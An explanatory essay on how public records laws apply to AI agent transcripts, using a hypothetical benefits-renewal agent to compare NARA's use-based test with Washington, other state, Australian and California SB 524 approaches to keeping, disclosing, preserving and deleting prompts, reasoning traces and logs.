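# Keeping or deleting AI agent transcripts under public records law

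## What an AI agent leaves behind and which duties apply to it

Unlike a chatbot, which only answers, an AI agent uses software tools to work through a task in several steps. Each run produces a transcript containing the agent's starting instructions, the material it retrieved, the text it wrote, the requests it sent to other systems and the responses it received. Government agencies and regulated firms are starting to give agents work that employees used to do, and records laws already cover that work. Those laws determine which parts of a transcript an organisation must keep and for how long, who may read them, and when the organisation may or must delete them.

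### A benefits renewal

Suppose a household gets food assistance from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and health cover from Medicaid, both run by one state benefits agency under federal rules. When the household's renewal comes due, the agency passes it to an agent built on a commercial AI model. The agent reads the case file, queries the state's wage database and finds earnings that the household had not reported. It writes a reasoning trace (the text a model produces while working towards an answer) that compares the wage figure with the income limit. It then calls a tool that suspends payment under both programmes, and it sends the household a letter. No caseworker looks at any of this while it happens.

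States have not gone quite this far. Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought software that flags doubtful SNAP cases. Officials in all three states describe it as help for caseworkers, who still make the decisions. A federal regulation, *Program administration and personnel requirements* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), also requires the state personnel who certify SNAP households to be merit-system employees, which probably rules out an agent deciding alone.

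The parts of the example do exist, though. California Health Care Foundation's *How AI-Powered Outreach Is Helping Californians Keep Their Medi-Cal Coverage* describes a Medicaid health plan whose agents call, text and e-mail members about renewals and operate software systems on their own, while county officials still decide eligibility. The workload will grow from 2027, when both programmes will recheck eligibility more often. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who already sees some of that work going to AI.

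### The parts of the transcript and who holds them

| Part | In the renewal | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Standing text that sets out the task, the income rules and the permitted tools | The agency or its contractor; the AI provider receives a copy with each request |
| Prompt | The request that starts the run, which the case system generates on the renewal date | The agency; the provider receives a copy |
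| Retrieved documents | The application, pay slips and earlier notices | The agency's case system; the provider receives whatever the agent reads |
| Reasoning trace | The comparison of wages with the income limit | The provider; the agency may get a summary |
| Tool calls and results | The wage query and its answer; the command to suspend payment | The agency's agent software and the provider; the wage database and payment system keep their own entries |
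| Letter | The notice of suspension | The agency and the household |
| Audit trail | The log of which account did what, and when | Whoever runs each system: AI platform, wage database, payment system |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a similar list for people who investigate harm from agents. It adds the logs of the scaffolding, the ordinary code around a model that assembles its inputs and carries its outputs to tools. The paper also notes that even a complete log can miss things. For example, an agent that works through a web browser may leave a full set of screen images, but none of them will show whether someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Similarly, the transcript of the renewal contains the command to suspend payment, but the payment system's own entry is better proof that payment stopped.

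How long the provider's copy lasts depends on the contract and the product. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses from its programming interface in abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires. Some of its services for agents store the run until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses once a request is complete, but some services, including those that store agent runs, are not eligible. Data that the agent sends to an outside company's tool falls under that company's policy, so a single run can leave copies under several deletion rules, only some of which the agency chose.

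According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, no setting returns the raw text of the reasoning trace. The agency gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, and the empty field is the default on the newest models. It also gets an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which its software must send back unchanged as the run continues and which Anthropic's server decrypts. The agency may therefore have the complete reasoning behind a suspension in its files, in a form it cannot read.

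### Where an agent differs from a chatbot

An official using a chatbot types a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it, so a records officer classifying the exchange can ask that official what it was for. Agents remove the person from most of the steps. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* uses meeting scheduling as an example. At the lowest level of autonomy, the software suggests times and an employee sends the invitations. Two levels up, the employee types one sentence naming the people to invite, and the system does the rest under delegated permissions and reports back.

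The renewal lacks even that one sentence, because the case system started the run. No person wrote or read the wage database's answer before it became the input to the next step. Most tests for what counts as a record use verbs such as "made", "received" and "used". These verbs are easy to apply to a clerk, but somebody has to decide whether an agency "used" an intermediate step that no employee ever saw.

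An agent may also act without a document that orders and explains the action. In a paper office, a caseworker writes the reason for a suspension on a form, a supervisor signs it, and the payments office acts on it. In the agent's run, a tool call stops the money. The call is a line of structured text that might contain a function name, a case number and a reason code. If nobody keeps that line, the payment system shows a suspension and the case file holds a letter, but nothing connects them.

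Public Record Office Victoria, the archive of that Australian state, wants agencies to keep records establishing that an agent's actions were lawful and properly authorised, and to document the intermediate logic as well as the final decision. The Canadian advice is more detailed and more cautious. For each tool call, the log should show the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of parameters, in a system that the agent cannot alter. It should include the parameter values only where oversight, security or the integrity of the programme requires them. Applied strictly, this would produce a log showing that the agent passed on an income figure but not the figure itself, even though a wrong figure is what the household is most likely to dispute. Suspending someone's benefits surely falls within the exception for oversight, but an official has to decide this before the run, when the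 logging is set up.

Benefits agencies have previously been unable to explain much simpler software. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set Medicaid home care hours, told Axios that the state had "nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked mechanically" until it had been in use for more than a year and a half.

### Four duties

Four duties can apply to an AI agent's transcript: to keep records for a set time, to disclose them on request, to preserve evidence for litigation, and to delete personal data. These duties come from different bodies of law, and each has its own test for what it covers, though people often confuse them by calling them all "retention".

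**Keeping.** Agencies carry out this duty through a retention schedule, an approved list of how long they must keep each kind of record and what happens to it afterward, which is usually destruction. In King County, Washington, some categories have archival value, and the county's archives must take in or appraise those records. Once an ordinary record's retention period ends, the schedule itself authorizes the agency to destroy it. Washington has no special retention period for AI material, according to Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024), because the period depends on a record's content and function rather than its format.

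The renewal is subject to two retention periods. States must keep SNAP records for at least three years from the month each one originates, under the rule reproduced in OMB.report's *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart A*. The Medicaid rule, in eCFR's *State Organization and General Administration*, requires states to keep records while the case is active and for at least three years afterward. If the agent queries the wage database in 2027 and the household stays on Medicaid until 2040, the state must keep the record of that query until at least 2030 for SNAP and 2043 for Medicaid.

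The Medicaid rule also requires the state to keep the date and basis of any adverse action, all the evidence that supports it, including anything the agency obtained from third parties, and the notices it sent. The state must also keep evidence that an electronic data source returned nothing, so an empty reply to the agent's wage query belongs in the file. The rule does not mention reasoning traces. A trace is arguably the only place where anything like a "basis" is put into words, but the basis could instead be the wage figure and the income limit, which the file already contains. *Case Record Maintenance* (2025), a state Medicaid manual from the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services, defines the case record as the documents necessary to support all agency actions on the case and requires staff to keep it readily accessible. An encrypted trace would not be readily accessible,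 whether or not it is necessary to support the agency's action.

**Disclosing.** Open-records laws let outsiders ask for documents, and they often define a public record separately from the retention rules. In the District of Columbia the definition covers material that a public body prepared, owned, used, possessed or retained, and the D.C. Office of Open Government (2026) says that drafts written by AI may qualify. Some records can still be withheld. The suspension letter is plainly a record, and the agency must keep it for years, but a reporter who asks for it will not get it because federal law allows only certain users to receive information about SNAP households. The permitted users listed in State of Connecticut's *SNAP Confidentiality Regulation* include people directly connected with running the programme. The agency cannot withhold the system instructions on this ground, because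 they contain nothing about any household.

**Preserving.** A legal hold is an instruction to suspend deletion because litigation or an investigation is under way or expected. It identifies the dispute and the people and systems likely to have relevant material, and it overrides the retention schedule for that material until the matter ends. Some schedules have a similar override built in. For example, the SNAP funding rule, in the copy that FindLaw publishes, extends the usual three-year retention period until any lawsuit, claim or audit that began within it is resolved. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the penalties for losing electronic evidence.

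A litigation hold can cover material that was never a record. Suppose the agent wrote two versions of a letter explaining why a household's benefits were suspended. The first cited a missing form, the second cited unreported wages, and the agent sent the second. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which binds US federal agencies, a preliminary draft that nobody circulated may not be a record. A state with a similar test could let its agency delete the first draft the same day. But if the household has already threatened to sue over the true reason for the suspension, the agency must keep the draft, because it may be the best evidence.

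The hold also has to reach whoever has the records before they are deleted. If the agent runs on 1 March and the agency first hears of a dispute in May, a provider that deletes after 30 days has nothing left to preserve. Under zero data retention, the provider would have had nothing to preserve even on 2 March. Anything the agency did not save in its own systems is then lost, as is any reasoning trace it never received in readable form.

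**Deleting.** The wage data is covered by a federal regulation on unemployment-insurance data, reprinted by CustomsMobile. It requires recipients other than courts to dispose of the data once it has served its purpose, along with any copies the agency or its contractors have made. European data-protection law has a more general rule, storage limitation, which lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. A caseworker who looked up the wages might have copied the figure once, into a form. After the agent's run, the figure may appear in the tool result, the reasoning trace, the letter, the agency's log and the provider's log, and the agency has to know about every copy to delete them all.

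The duty to delete seems to conflict with the Medicaid rule, which requires the agency to keep what it obtained from third parties. The natural way to reconcile them is to treat documenting the decision as part of the purpose, so that the duty to delete applies only once the retention period ends. This justifies keeping the copy in the case file, but it is a weak reason to keep the other copies, which no Medicaid auditor needs.

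### Four positions

People who disagree about agent transcripts mostly disagree about which of these duties should set the default. The National Archives decides whether a transcript is a record by how the agency uses it, for example by relying on it in a decision, circulating it or taking it into its own systems for official business. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) sets a wider test, under which a transcript is a record if it comes from conducting public business, even through an employee's personal AI account. Supporters of early deletion regard a stored transcript as an ongoing risk to the people it describes, and they can point to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) as evidence that a provider can run a commercial service without keeping prompts or answers. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers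 to store complete logs by default for an initial period, and longer if they are needed for an inquiry, so that investigators can work out why an agent caused harm.

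## The US National Archives' view: use makes a transcript a record

The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) oversees federal record-keeping, and agencies need its approval before they destroy any record. On 21 August 2026 its acting chief records officer, William Fischer, sent agencies a memo on AI materials, AC 11.2026. The memo's starting position is that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. The guidance covers only the Federal Records Act, not litigation, privacy, security or AI governance.

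### The definition and its four terms

The Federal Records Act (44 U.S.C. 3301) sets two tests for a record. First, an agency must have made or received the information under federal law or in connection with public business. Second, the agency must have preserved the information, or the information must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or for the value of its data. Duplicates kept only for convenience do not count. Nearly everything an official types into an AI system at work meets the first test, so most of the argument is about the second.

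As the National Archives reads the definition, an agency *makes* information when the agency, its employees or its contractors create or record it in the course of official duties. It *receives* information when its staff, or someone acting for them, accept or collect it. The National Archives adds that an agency has not necessarily received what a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively stores, unless someone captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. *Preserved* means filed or otherwise systematically kept. For example, an agency may decide that staff who use AI to search for documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) must file their prompts with the request, in case the agency later has to explain the search in a sworn declaration. *Appropriate for preservation* covers material that the agency ought to keep even though its written policies don't mention it.

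NARA then lists six circumstances for agencies to weigh: whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, shared it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or has to keep it anyway for business or legal reasons. The list begins with "such as" and gives no weights, so an official cannot tell whether one factor is enough or four are needed. Each agency has "principal responsibility" for deciding what counts as a record, although under the statute, as GovInfo publishes it, the Archivist's determination binds every agency.

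The memo's examples sort most common materials by use:

| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for more than personal convenience | Early research questions that the employee never shared or used |
| Outputs | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Query results that the agency never acts on |
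| Meeting summaries | Circulated, or serving as the official record of the meeting | Notes for the user's own recollection |
| Audit trails | Captured and used for official business, such as an investigation | Kept for one employee's convenience, or never acted on |
| Software | Code that the agency wrote, commissioned or significantly modified | Commercial products such as Gemini and ChatGPT |
| Training data | Copies of agency records | Purchased data that must go back to the vendor |

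NARA's entry on commercial products concerns the software itself, and a prompt to ChatGPT can be a record like any other prompt. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* mistakenly reported that uses of Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not records.

Two scenarios illustrate the test. In the first, an employee exploring topics for a white paper leaves the audit-trail feature on in case she wants to look back at her questions. She then changes the paper's focus and never uses, shares or saves the material, so it is probably not a record. In the second, an agency keeps a trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. Security staff suspect one employee of misusing resources, copy out that person's activity for a set period and investigate. The extract is now a federal record, which the agency's file plan assigns to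 the investigation's case file. Until then, the trail could stay on the platform without being a record, because NARA holds that keeping material in the AI system does not by itself make it a record.

That position is in tension with the regulation behind it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) defines "preserved" as filing, storing or any other systematic maintenance by the agency, and an agency that logs all its employees' AI use is surely maintaining those logs systematically. NARA's best answer is the rest of the statutory sentence, which requires preservation *as evidence* or for the data's value. A log that engineers keep for troubleshooting may not be kept for either purpose. But an agency that keeps the log in case it needs to investigate someone is keeping it as evidence, which closely matches the second scenario.

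### Disposal under General Records Schedule 5.2

Agencies may destroy non-records without approval, but they may destroy records only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. The memo first refers them to two items in the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023). Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs for only a short time, generally under 180 days. The agency may destroy them when that need ends. Item 020 covers intermediary records, which exist solely to create a later record. An agency may destroy these once the later record exists and the agency has no further business use for them.

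The memo's summary leaves out the condition that matters most for a decision. Neither item covers a record that the agency requires to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". The memo mentions only legal and financial obligations for transitory records, and no such condition for intermediary ones. A records officer working from the memo alone could destroy a reasoning trace as soon as the final letter went out, without first asking, as the schedule requires, whether the trace showed how the decision was made. The schedule presumably prevails, since it is the legal authority for the destruction and agencies still work from it. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), for example, which the department updated in the month of the memo, keeps the opening statement that these records do not document significant decisions or actions.

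The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives examples that resemble an agent's working material. Ad hoc queries on electronic systems count as intermediary records when they are used in a later report, and so do routine or rough calculations. An early version of a document is not intermediary if it contains comments that show decision-making and the final version lacks them.

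AI material outside both items follows the schedule for the kind of record it became. An e-mail that AI drafted falls under the e-mail schedule, and a report falls under the schedule for that report. NARA regards the involvement of AI as secondary.

### Why use is an attractive test

The most practical argument for NARA's approach is the volume of prompts. An official quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* put the number of AI users across government at over 3.4 million in May 2026. If each of them sent ten prompts a working day, the government would produce 34 million prompts daily, many of them about how to word an e-mail. Someone would have to match every prompt to a records schedule, and anyone looking for an important exchange would have to search through the rest. Judge Ginsburg (1999) recounted in *Public Citizen v. John Carlin, Archivist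 of the United States* that when Congress wrote the disposal law, its main concern was that agencies kept too many records.

The test also treats AI much as the law already treats paper. An analyst who jots possible topics on a pad and throws the sheet away has destroyed no record. Under the regulation, rough notes and drafts become records only if other employees had access to them for official purposes and they add something unique to an understanding of what the agency did. If the analyst types the same notes into a chatbot, the main difference is that the software keeps a copy, and a vendor's default setting seems a poor reason to change the notes' legal status. Even when the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the White House over its e-mail in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), it said there was no duty to save "every scrap of paper".

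Agency officials also know which queries contributed to a decision and which did not, and an archivist in Washington could not judge that for every office. The regulation already defines material as appropriate for preservation "in the judgment of the agency".

This reasoning fits chatbots better than agents. A benefits agent might run a hundred thousand times a year, but the runs are all of one kind, so a single entry in a records schedule could cover them without anyone sorting prompts. The comparison with rough notes also depends on the analyst still being there to explain her thinking, and after an agent's run there is no such person.

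### The objection from oversight

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. The objection has force because NARA's test depends on several facts that agencies control, including whether they save prompts in their own systems, whether they circulate them and what their contracts say about the vendor's copy. In *Armstrong*, the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier finding that agencies have "a built-in incentive to dispose of records" of their mistakes. Marcum (2026) also complained that there seems to have been no opportunity to comment on the policy.

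Others want a different starting point. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) treats prompts like the names of people who help make policy, as information the public is entitled to. Washington State's public-business test is another possible starting point.

NARA's memo partly addresses this by restating agencies' duties to document decisions, enable proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the rights of people the government affects. Agencies still have those duties when a particular prompt is a non-record. If an official asks a chatbot to choose between two grant applicants and follows its advice, the official must still document the choice. Relying on the answer in a decision is also a reason to treat the answer itself as a record.

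NARA's view is weakest when an exchange stays on the vendor's platform. If the official never saves the exchange, the agency can use NARA's reading of "received" to argue that it never had the record. The official can then justify the decision with reasons that the chatbot never gave, and the only evidence of the difference is a transcript that the agency can let expire. The critics seem right about this, at least for exchanges that influence a decision and stay outside agency systems.

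### The benefits agent under NARA's test

States run SNAP and Medicaid, and state law governs the files, so suppose a federal agency ran the same renewal with the same agent. NARA's memo covers five common uses of AI: researching a question, summarising documents, drafting, writing up a meeting and revising text. All five involve a person giving the prompt, which did not happen in the renewal.

Some parts of the run are easy to classify as records. The command that suspended payment is clearly official business, because it changed an agency system and the household's money depends on it. The agency also relied on the wage database's answer and sent the letter in its own name. The standing instructions resemble the "algorithms, models, or code" that NARA lists as likely records when an agency writes them, although plain-English instructions to a model are not obviously code. If they are not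 code, they probably still qualify as documentation of how the agency carries out its policy.

It is harder to decide whether the reasoning trace is a record. The trace arose in official business, but whether the agency relied on it depends on what reliance means. If feeding into the agent's next step is enough, the agency relied on the trace in every case processed. If a person must read something and act on it, the agency relied on no part of the run. The memo does not address this question or mention reasoning traces, tool calls or agents.

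The regulation on working files raises a similar difficulty about circulation, because it requires that employees "other than the creator" had access to them. A trace that nobody opened might fail that requirement, or it might pass because the agency stored it in a case file that any caseworker could open. The regulation's definition of "made" also refers to agency *personnel*, and an agent is not one of them. NARA's wording is more useful here because it also covers records made by agencies themselves. An agency that uses software to process its renewals has presumably made whatever the software writes.

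Under the regulation, an agency that cannot clearly determine whether material is a record should treat it as one. The memo refers to this rule without repeating it. Whether an agent's trace is a record under the Act is very unclear, so a federal agency should, for now, keep any traces it holds under a records schedule.

That rule helps only with traces the agency holds. The same regulation requires agencies' contracts to state that the government owns, and will receive, the records needed to document contractors' work. It also makes data a contractor creates for government use a federal record once the data falls under the government's legal control. An agency could therefore secure the provider's logs by contract, but only before the first run. In EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center,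 saw this problem in the Department of Homeland Security's terms with OpenAI, where a clause did not make clear whether prompts or outputs were records. Zhou also doubted that the department could search what the company stored.

### Whether the letter can stand in for the run

An agency might accept that the transcript is a record and still argue that the letter makes it redundant. The White House made a similar argument about e-mail. On 19 January 1989, the last full day of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the National Security Archive, a private research group, requested everything on the e-mail systems of the National Security Council and the Executive Office of the President. It and others also sued to stop the material from being destroyed. The government replied that staff had been told to print any message that counted as a record, so the electronic versions were only spare copies.

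The D.C. Circuit rejected this because the print-outs omitted information. A message to a distribution list might show only "List A" instead of the recipients' names, and the print-outs did not show when a recipient had opened a message. The court held that the electronic original remains a record unless the paper version includes all its significant material, and that the Act does not provide for keeping a summary in place of the original. It also required agencies to check periodically how employees were handling electronic records, which the White House had left to each employee.

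Six years later the same court decided when agencies could delete the original. A 1995 schedule directed agencies to delete e-mails and word-processing files once they had copied them to a record-keeping system, which could be on paper. The advocacy group Public Citizen persuaded a district judge to strike the schedule down. Ginsburg reversed that ruling because the schedule required a complete copy. Agencies had to keep the names and dates on each e-mail and, on the Archivist's interpretation, even the hidden comments in a word-processing file. Carlin announced in *Statement by John W. Carlin, Archivist of the United States* (2000) that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case.

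By this standard, the household's letter is a poor substitute for the transcript. It might state that the agency found unreported wages, but it would not show when the agent queried the database, which account sent the suspension command or which version of the instructions was in force. The letter leaves out more than the White House print-outs did, because they contained the whole message. A provider's summary of the reasoning trace has the same defect. Keeping the encrypted original would not fix this, because the regulation requires agencies to be able to access and retrieve their electronic records.

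The two cases leave agencies a way to delete some traces. *Armstrong* concerned material that indisputably included records, so it does not help a household if the agency decides that the trace never became a record. The court also left agencies free to destroy minor records with the Archivist's approval, which item 020 of the schedule gives in advance. Whether item 020 covers a trace depends on its contents. If the agent only compared the wage figure with the income limit, the trace looks like a routine calculation, and the agency could delete it after sending the letter, provided it did not need the trace to meet a legal duty. If the agent also considered whether the earnings belonged to a relative with a similar name and dismissed the idea, the trace shows decision-making that the letter does not, and item 020 does not apply. The agency would have to read every trace to tell the two kinds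 apart, so it would be simpler to keep them all for as long as the case file.

### A trail that becomes a record too late

In NARA's second scenario, the security staff could capture the audit trail because the agency still had it, though nothing in the memo's account of audit trails required the agency to keep it. Before anyone became suspicious, the trail was a non-record, and the regulation says agencies *should* purge non-records when they no longer need them for reference. An agency that followed this advice might delete its trail after 60 days and discover on day 90 that it needed to investigate. With AI agents, problems could easily take longer to discover. A household may take months to work out that someone else's wages are in its file, and an error that affects thousands of renewals may be found only in an audit.

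The statute offers a better answer than the scenario does, because an agency can apply its test, "appropriate for preservation", on the day of the run, before any investigation. The same is true of NARA's sixth factor, the need to keep material for legal or business reasons. An agency that suspends people's income can foresee that some of them will dispute it, so it could classify the trail as a record from the start, and the memo would not prevent this. *Armstrong* may even support doing so, since the court refused to let officials declare seven years of substantive e-mail unfit for preservation without having surveyed it.

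But the ruling concerned messages that already existed. The D.C. Circuit added that it was not requiring agencies to create additional documents for researchers or investigators. NARA notes that some AI products let users switch off the audit trail, and an agency that switched off an agent's logging would have no log to classify. The agency would still have a duty to document its decisions adequately, and perhaps it could not do so without the log, but that duty is very general, and a court would have to infer a logging requirement from it.

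Courts can do little once material has been deleted. After senior officials discussed strikes on Yemen in a Signal chat in March 2025, the watchdog group American Oversight sued under the Federal Records Act. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the group believed the app would delete the messages automatically. The judge found that the group had not shown that the court could provide any remedy for messages already deleted. For the surviving messages, the judge was willing only to order officials to notify the Archivist and refer the matter to the Attorney General.

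### The Army's reverse order

The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection* (2025), a memo its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, issued a year before NARA's, requires the owners of AI systems to capture every aspect of an interaction, including inputs, outputs and iterations. They must then identify which elements qualify as records, compare them with the retention schedules and document how they decided. Garciga said he was concerned that people could use AI to get round records rules, privacy safeguards and FOIA "on a large scale".

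This largely removes the timing problem, because the trail exists before anyone has to classify it. It also places the duty on whoever runs the system, which suits an agent better than rules for users, since an agent may not have one. However, the Army too wrote of "user interactions" and did not mention software that acts alone. NARA's guidance does not forbid the approach, since it leaves the main responsibility with each agency.

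The Army memo is less clear about what happens after capture. One paragraph requires system owners to retain all user interactions as official records, but the next requires them to determine which parts qualify. Garciga also told personnel to minimise data collection but did not explain how to reconcile that with capturing everything.

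## The state and local view: public business makes a transcript a record

Washington State Archives advised state and local agencies in June 2024 that both the input and the output of an exchange with generative AI are public records if the exchange involves public business. Unlike NARA's test, Washington's does not depend on whether anyone saved, circulated or relied on the exchange. The advice is still current, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, relied on it in October 2026.

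### Broad definition, short retention

The rule follows from the state's definition of a public record, which covers documents in any physical form that an agency made or received in connection with public business. The definition has no equivalent of the second federal test, which concerns preservation.

Agencies can still delete many of these records quickly, and Washington State Archives warns that keeping everything leads to chaos. The retention period depends on what the interaction was about and why it took place. If an official used a chatbot as a sounding board, the exchange falls under a category for brainstorming, and the agency can delete it when it is no longer needed. If the official used the chatbot to develop an ordinance, the exchange follows the retention schedule for developing ordinances.

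MRSC thinks agencies most likely don't have to keep a prompt by itself. The local-government schedule lets them discard internet browsing histories when they no longer need them, and a list of prompts serves much the same purpose. Washington and NARA therefore treat everyday prompts nearly the same way, but a Washington agency needs an entry in a schedule before it deletes anything. A prompt is probably open to a public records request until the agency deletes it.

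King County's *Records Management Guidance Generative AI* (2026) applies the rule to Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the county has set to delete chats after 30 days on the assumption that most of them are transitory. But chats used to develop policies, budgets or contracts must be kept for six years, those for job postings and interview questions for three years, and those for media releases and internal reports for two. Chats used for brainstorming, drafting and editing have no required retention period.

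These categories overlap. An employee who asks Copilot to tighten a clause in a contract is editing, which has no retention period, but is also helping to develop a contract, which has a six-year retention period. The employee has 30 days to decide which applies. Keeping the chat means copying each prompt and answer by hand into another document and filing it. The county also describes a way to export answers to Word, but it takes more steps and leaves out the prompts.

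Washington has therefore settled whether the chat is a record, but the person who typed it still decides whether it is worth keeping. The software deletes the chat if that person does nothing.

### Indiana, North Carolina and Florida

The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Records Management & Artificial Intelligence* also says that employees who use a personal AI account for state business create public records, even though state policy forbids them to use one. Not every state would treat personal accounts this way. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that members of a state commission who e-mail and text about its work on private devices are not acting for the commission, so the open-records law does not cover those messages, according to The Lexington Times' *Kentucky Supreme Court limits public records access on private devices*.

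Indiana also says that the more an agency relies on an AI system to make decisions, the more it should keep of the prompts, source data, system design and decision criteria behind those decisions.

North Carolina's public records law covers whatever an agency makes or receives in public business. UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026) treats chatbot prompts as records an official makes and outputs as records an official receives. Agencies may destroy drafts after final approval only if the drafts "are no longer necessary to support the analysis or conclusions" of the final record. If an official asks a chatbot to help choose between two qualified job candidates, the agency may have to keep the exchange as a personnel record.

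The North Carolina analysis is most useful on records that a vendor holds. The city of Charlotte hired the consultancy Ernst & Young to survey its council members and argued that the answers were not public records because they existed only on the firm's servers. In 2023 the state's Court of Appeals disagreed. The city's contract entitled it to the data on request during the contract and for three years afterward, and the court held that this right amounted to possession. It warned that the city's argument would create "a clear path to hide huge swaths of governmental work". NARA, by contrast, accepts that an agency may never have received what an AI platform passively stores. The School of Government expects courts to spend years working out how far the Charlotte reasoning extends to AI accounts, where the right to retrieve a log may be less clear than in that contract.

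In June 2026 an association of Florida's cities published the most practical scheme of the three. Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use* is advice, not a state rule, and it sorts AI materials into three categories based on Florida's existing schedule:

| Category | What it covers | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitory materials | Quick prompts, test runs and exploratory queries with no bearing on an official decision or document | Until the city no longer needs it for its original purpose |
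| Working drafts | AI drafts that feed into official communications, agendas, reports or public-facing material, before anyone has finalised or approved them | Until the city issues the final approved version |
| Decision-supporting outputs | Summaries, analyses or recommendations that directly informed an official action, such as a permit or budget decision | As long as the related case or action |

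Any output that becomes part of a final record follows that record's retention schedule, and staff who are unsure should save the output and sort it later. The League also wants a short log of each use: the tool, the date and department, the purpose, whether a decision or document used the output, who approved it, and whether it involved sensitive data. If a chat were deleted, such a log could at least show that it had existed.

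The League's question of whether an output "directly informed" a decision is very close to NARA's question about reliance. The League uses the answer to set a retention period, while NARA uses it to help decide whether the Federal Records Act applies. A Florida city that deletes an analysis too early therefore has to explain which category it used, whereas a federal agency can reply that the analysis was never a record.

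### Australia's risk-based rule

The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* takes a position between the two American views. It starts from the same point as Washington, since all AI content that an Australian federal agency creates or receives is a Commonwealth record. Agencies then decide what to keep according to risk, and they may destroy low-value material as a "normal administrative practice", the Australian term for routine disposal that needs no specific authority.

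Agencies can dispose of most prompts, minor drafts for routine documents, and rough transcripts of low-level meetings once they have accepted formal minutes. They have to keep outputs that contribute significantly to a high-value record or that they rely on in a decision, and they may also need to keep the prompts that produced those outputs. If the risk assessment calls for keeping prompts and the agency has no way to do so, the archive suggests asking whether AI is appropriate for the task, which none of the American guidance does.

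The weakness is that agencies assess their own risk, which leaves them some of the discretion that critics dislike in NARA's test. Their discretion is narrower, though, because they cannot argue that a troublesome output falls outside the Archives Act.

State Records of South Australia's *Artificial intelligence and information management*, which explicitly covers agentic AI, gives a good example of a prompt worth keeping. An official asks the AI to study four earlier refusals and draft a letter rejecting the current application for the same reasons. Someone who read only the finished letter would not learn that the official had decided to refuse before the drafting began.

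### California names the document

California's legislature acted more directly with SB 524, which lists the AI material that police must keep. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, as Police1 reported in *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. It was unclear then whether the state's general records law covers prompts and outputs, and six months later *Public Records Act Meets AI* (Choi, 2026) still treated the question as open.

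The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, applies when an officer uses AI to write all or part of an official report. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the "first draft", meaning the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", and an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage that went into the report. The report must disclose the use of AI and name the program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The law covers tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation.

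The law responded to Draft One, a product from Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States. Draft One turns the cameras' audio into a draft report, which the officer edits and pastes into the department's records system. In July 2025 the digital-rights group EFF reported that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers. If an officer's testimony later contradicted the report, the officer could blame the software, and nobody could check that claim without the draft.

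Another Axon director defended the practice by comparing it to using a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The same comparison with rough notes makes NARA's test attractive. EFF replied that a word-processed draft has one author while a Draft One report has two. That seems right, because the first draft is the only evidence of what the software contributed.

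*SB 524* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) records the arguments over an earlier version of the bill. The Peace Officers Research Association of California objected to the labour and storage costs, and feared that honest mistakes in keeping drafts would look like deliberate violations. The California Public Defenders Association, the bill's sponsor, replied that Axon's Draft One could already do everything the bill required with a change of settings. The sponsor was wrong, at least about drafts, because Axon had to build a new feature, which it scheduled for December 2025 and attributed to new legislation.

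Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says the feature is off by default. When turned on, it saves the original draft but not the officer's edited versions or the notes that the officer types or speaks to the tool before the draft appears. Those notes are in effect the prompt, so a defence lawyer can see what the software wrote but not everything the officer told it to write. The statute does not require more. The committee's proposed text would have required the audit trail to identify whoever changed a report, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

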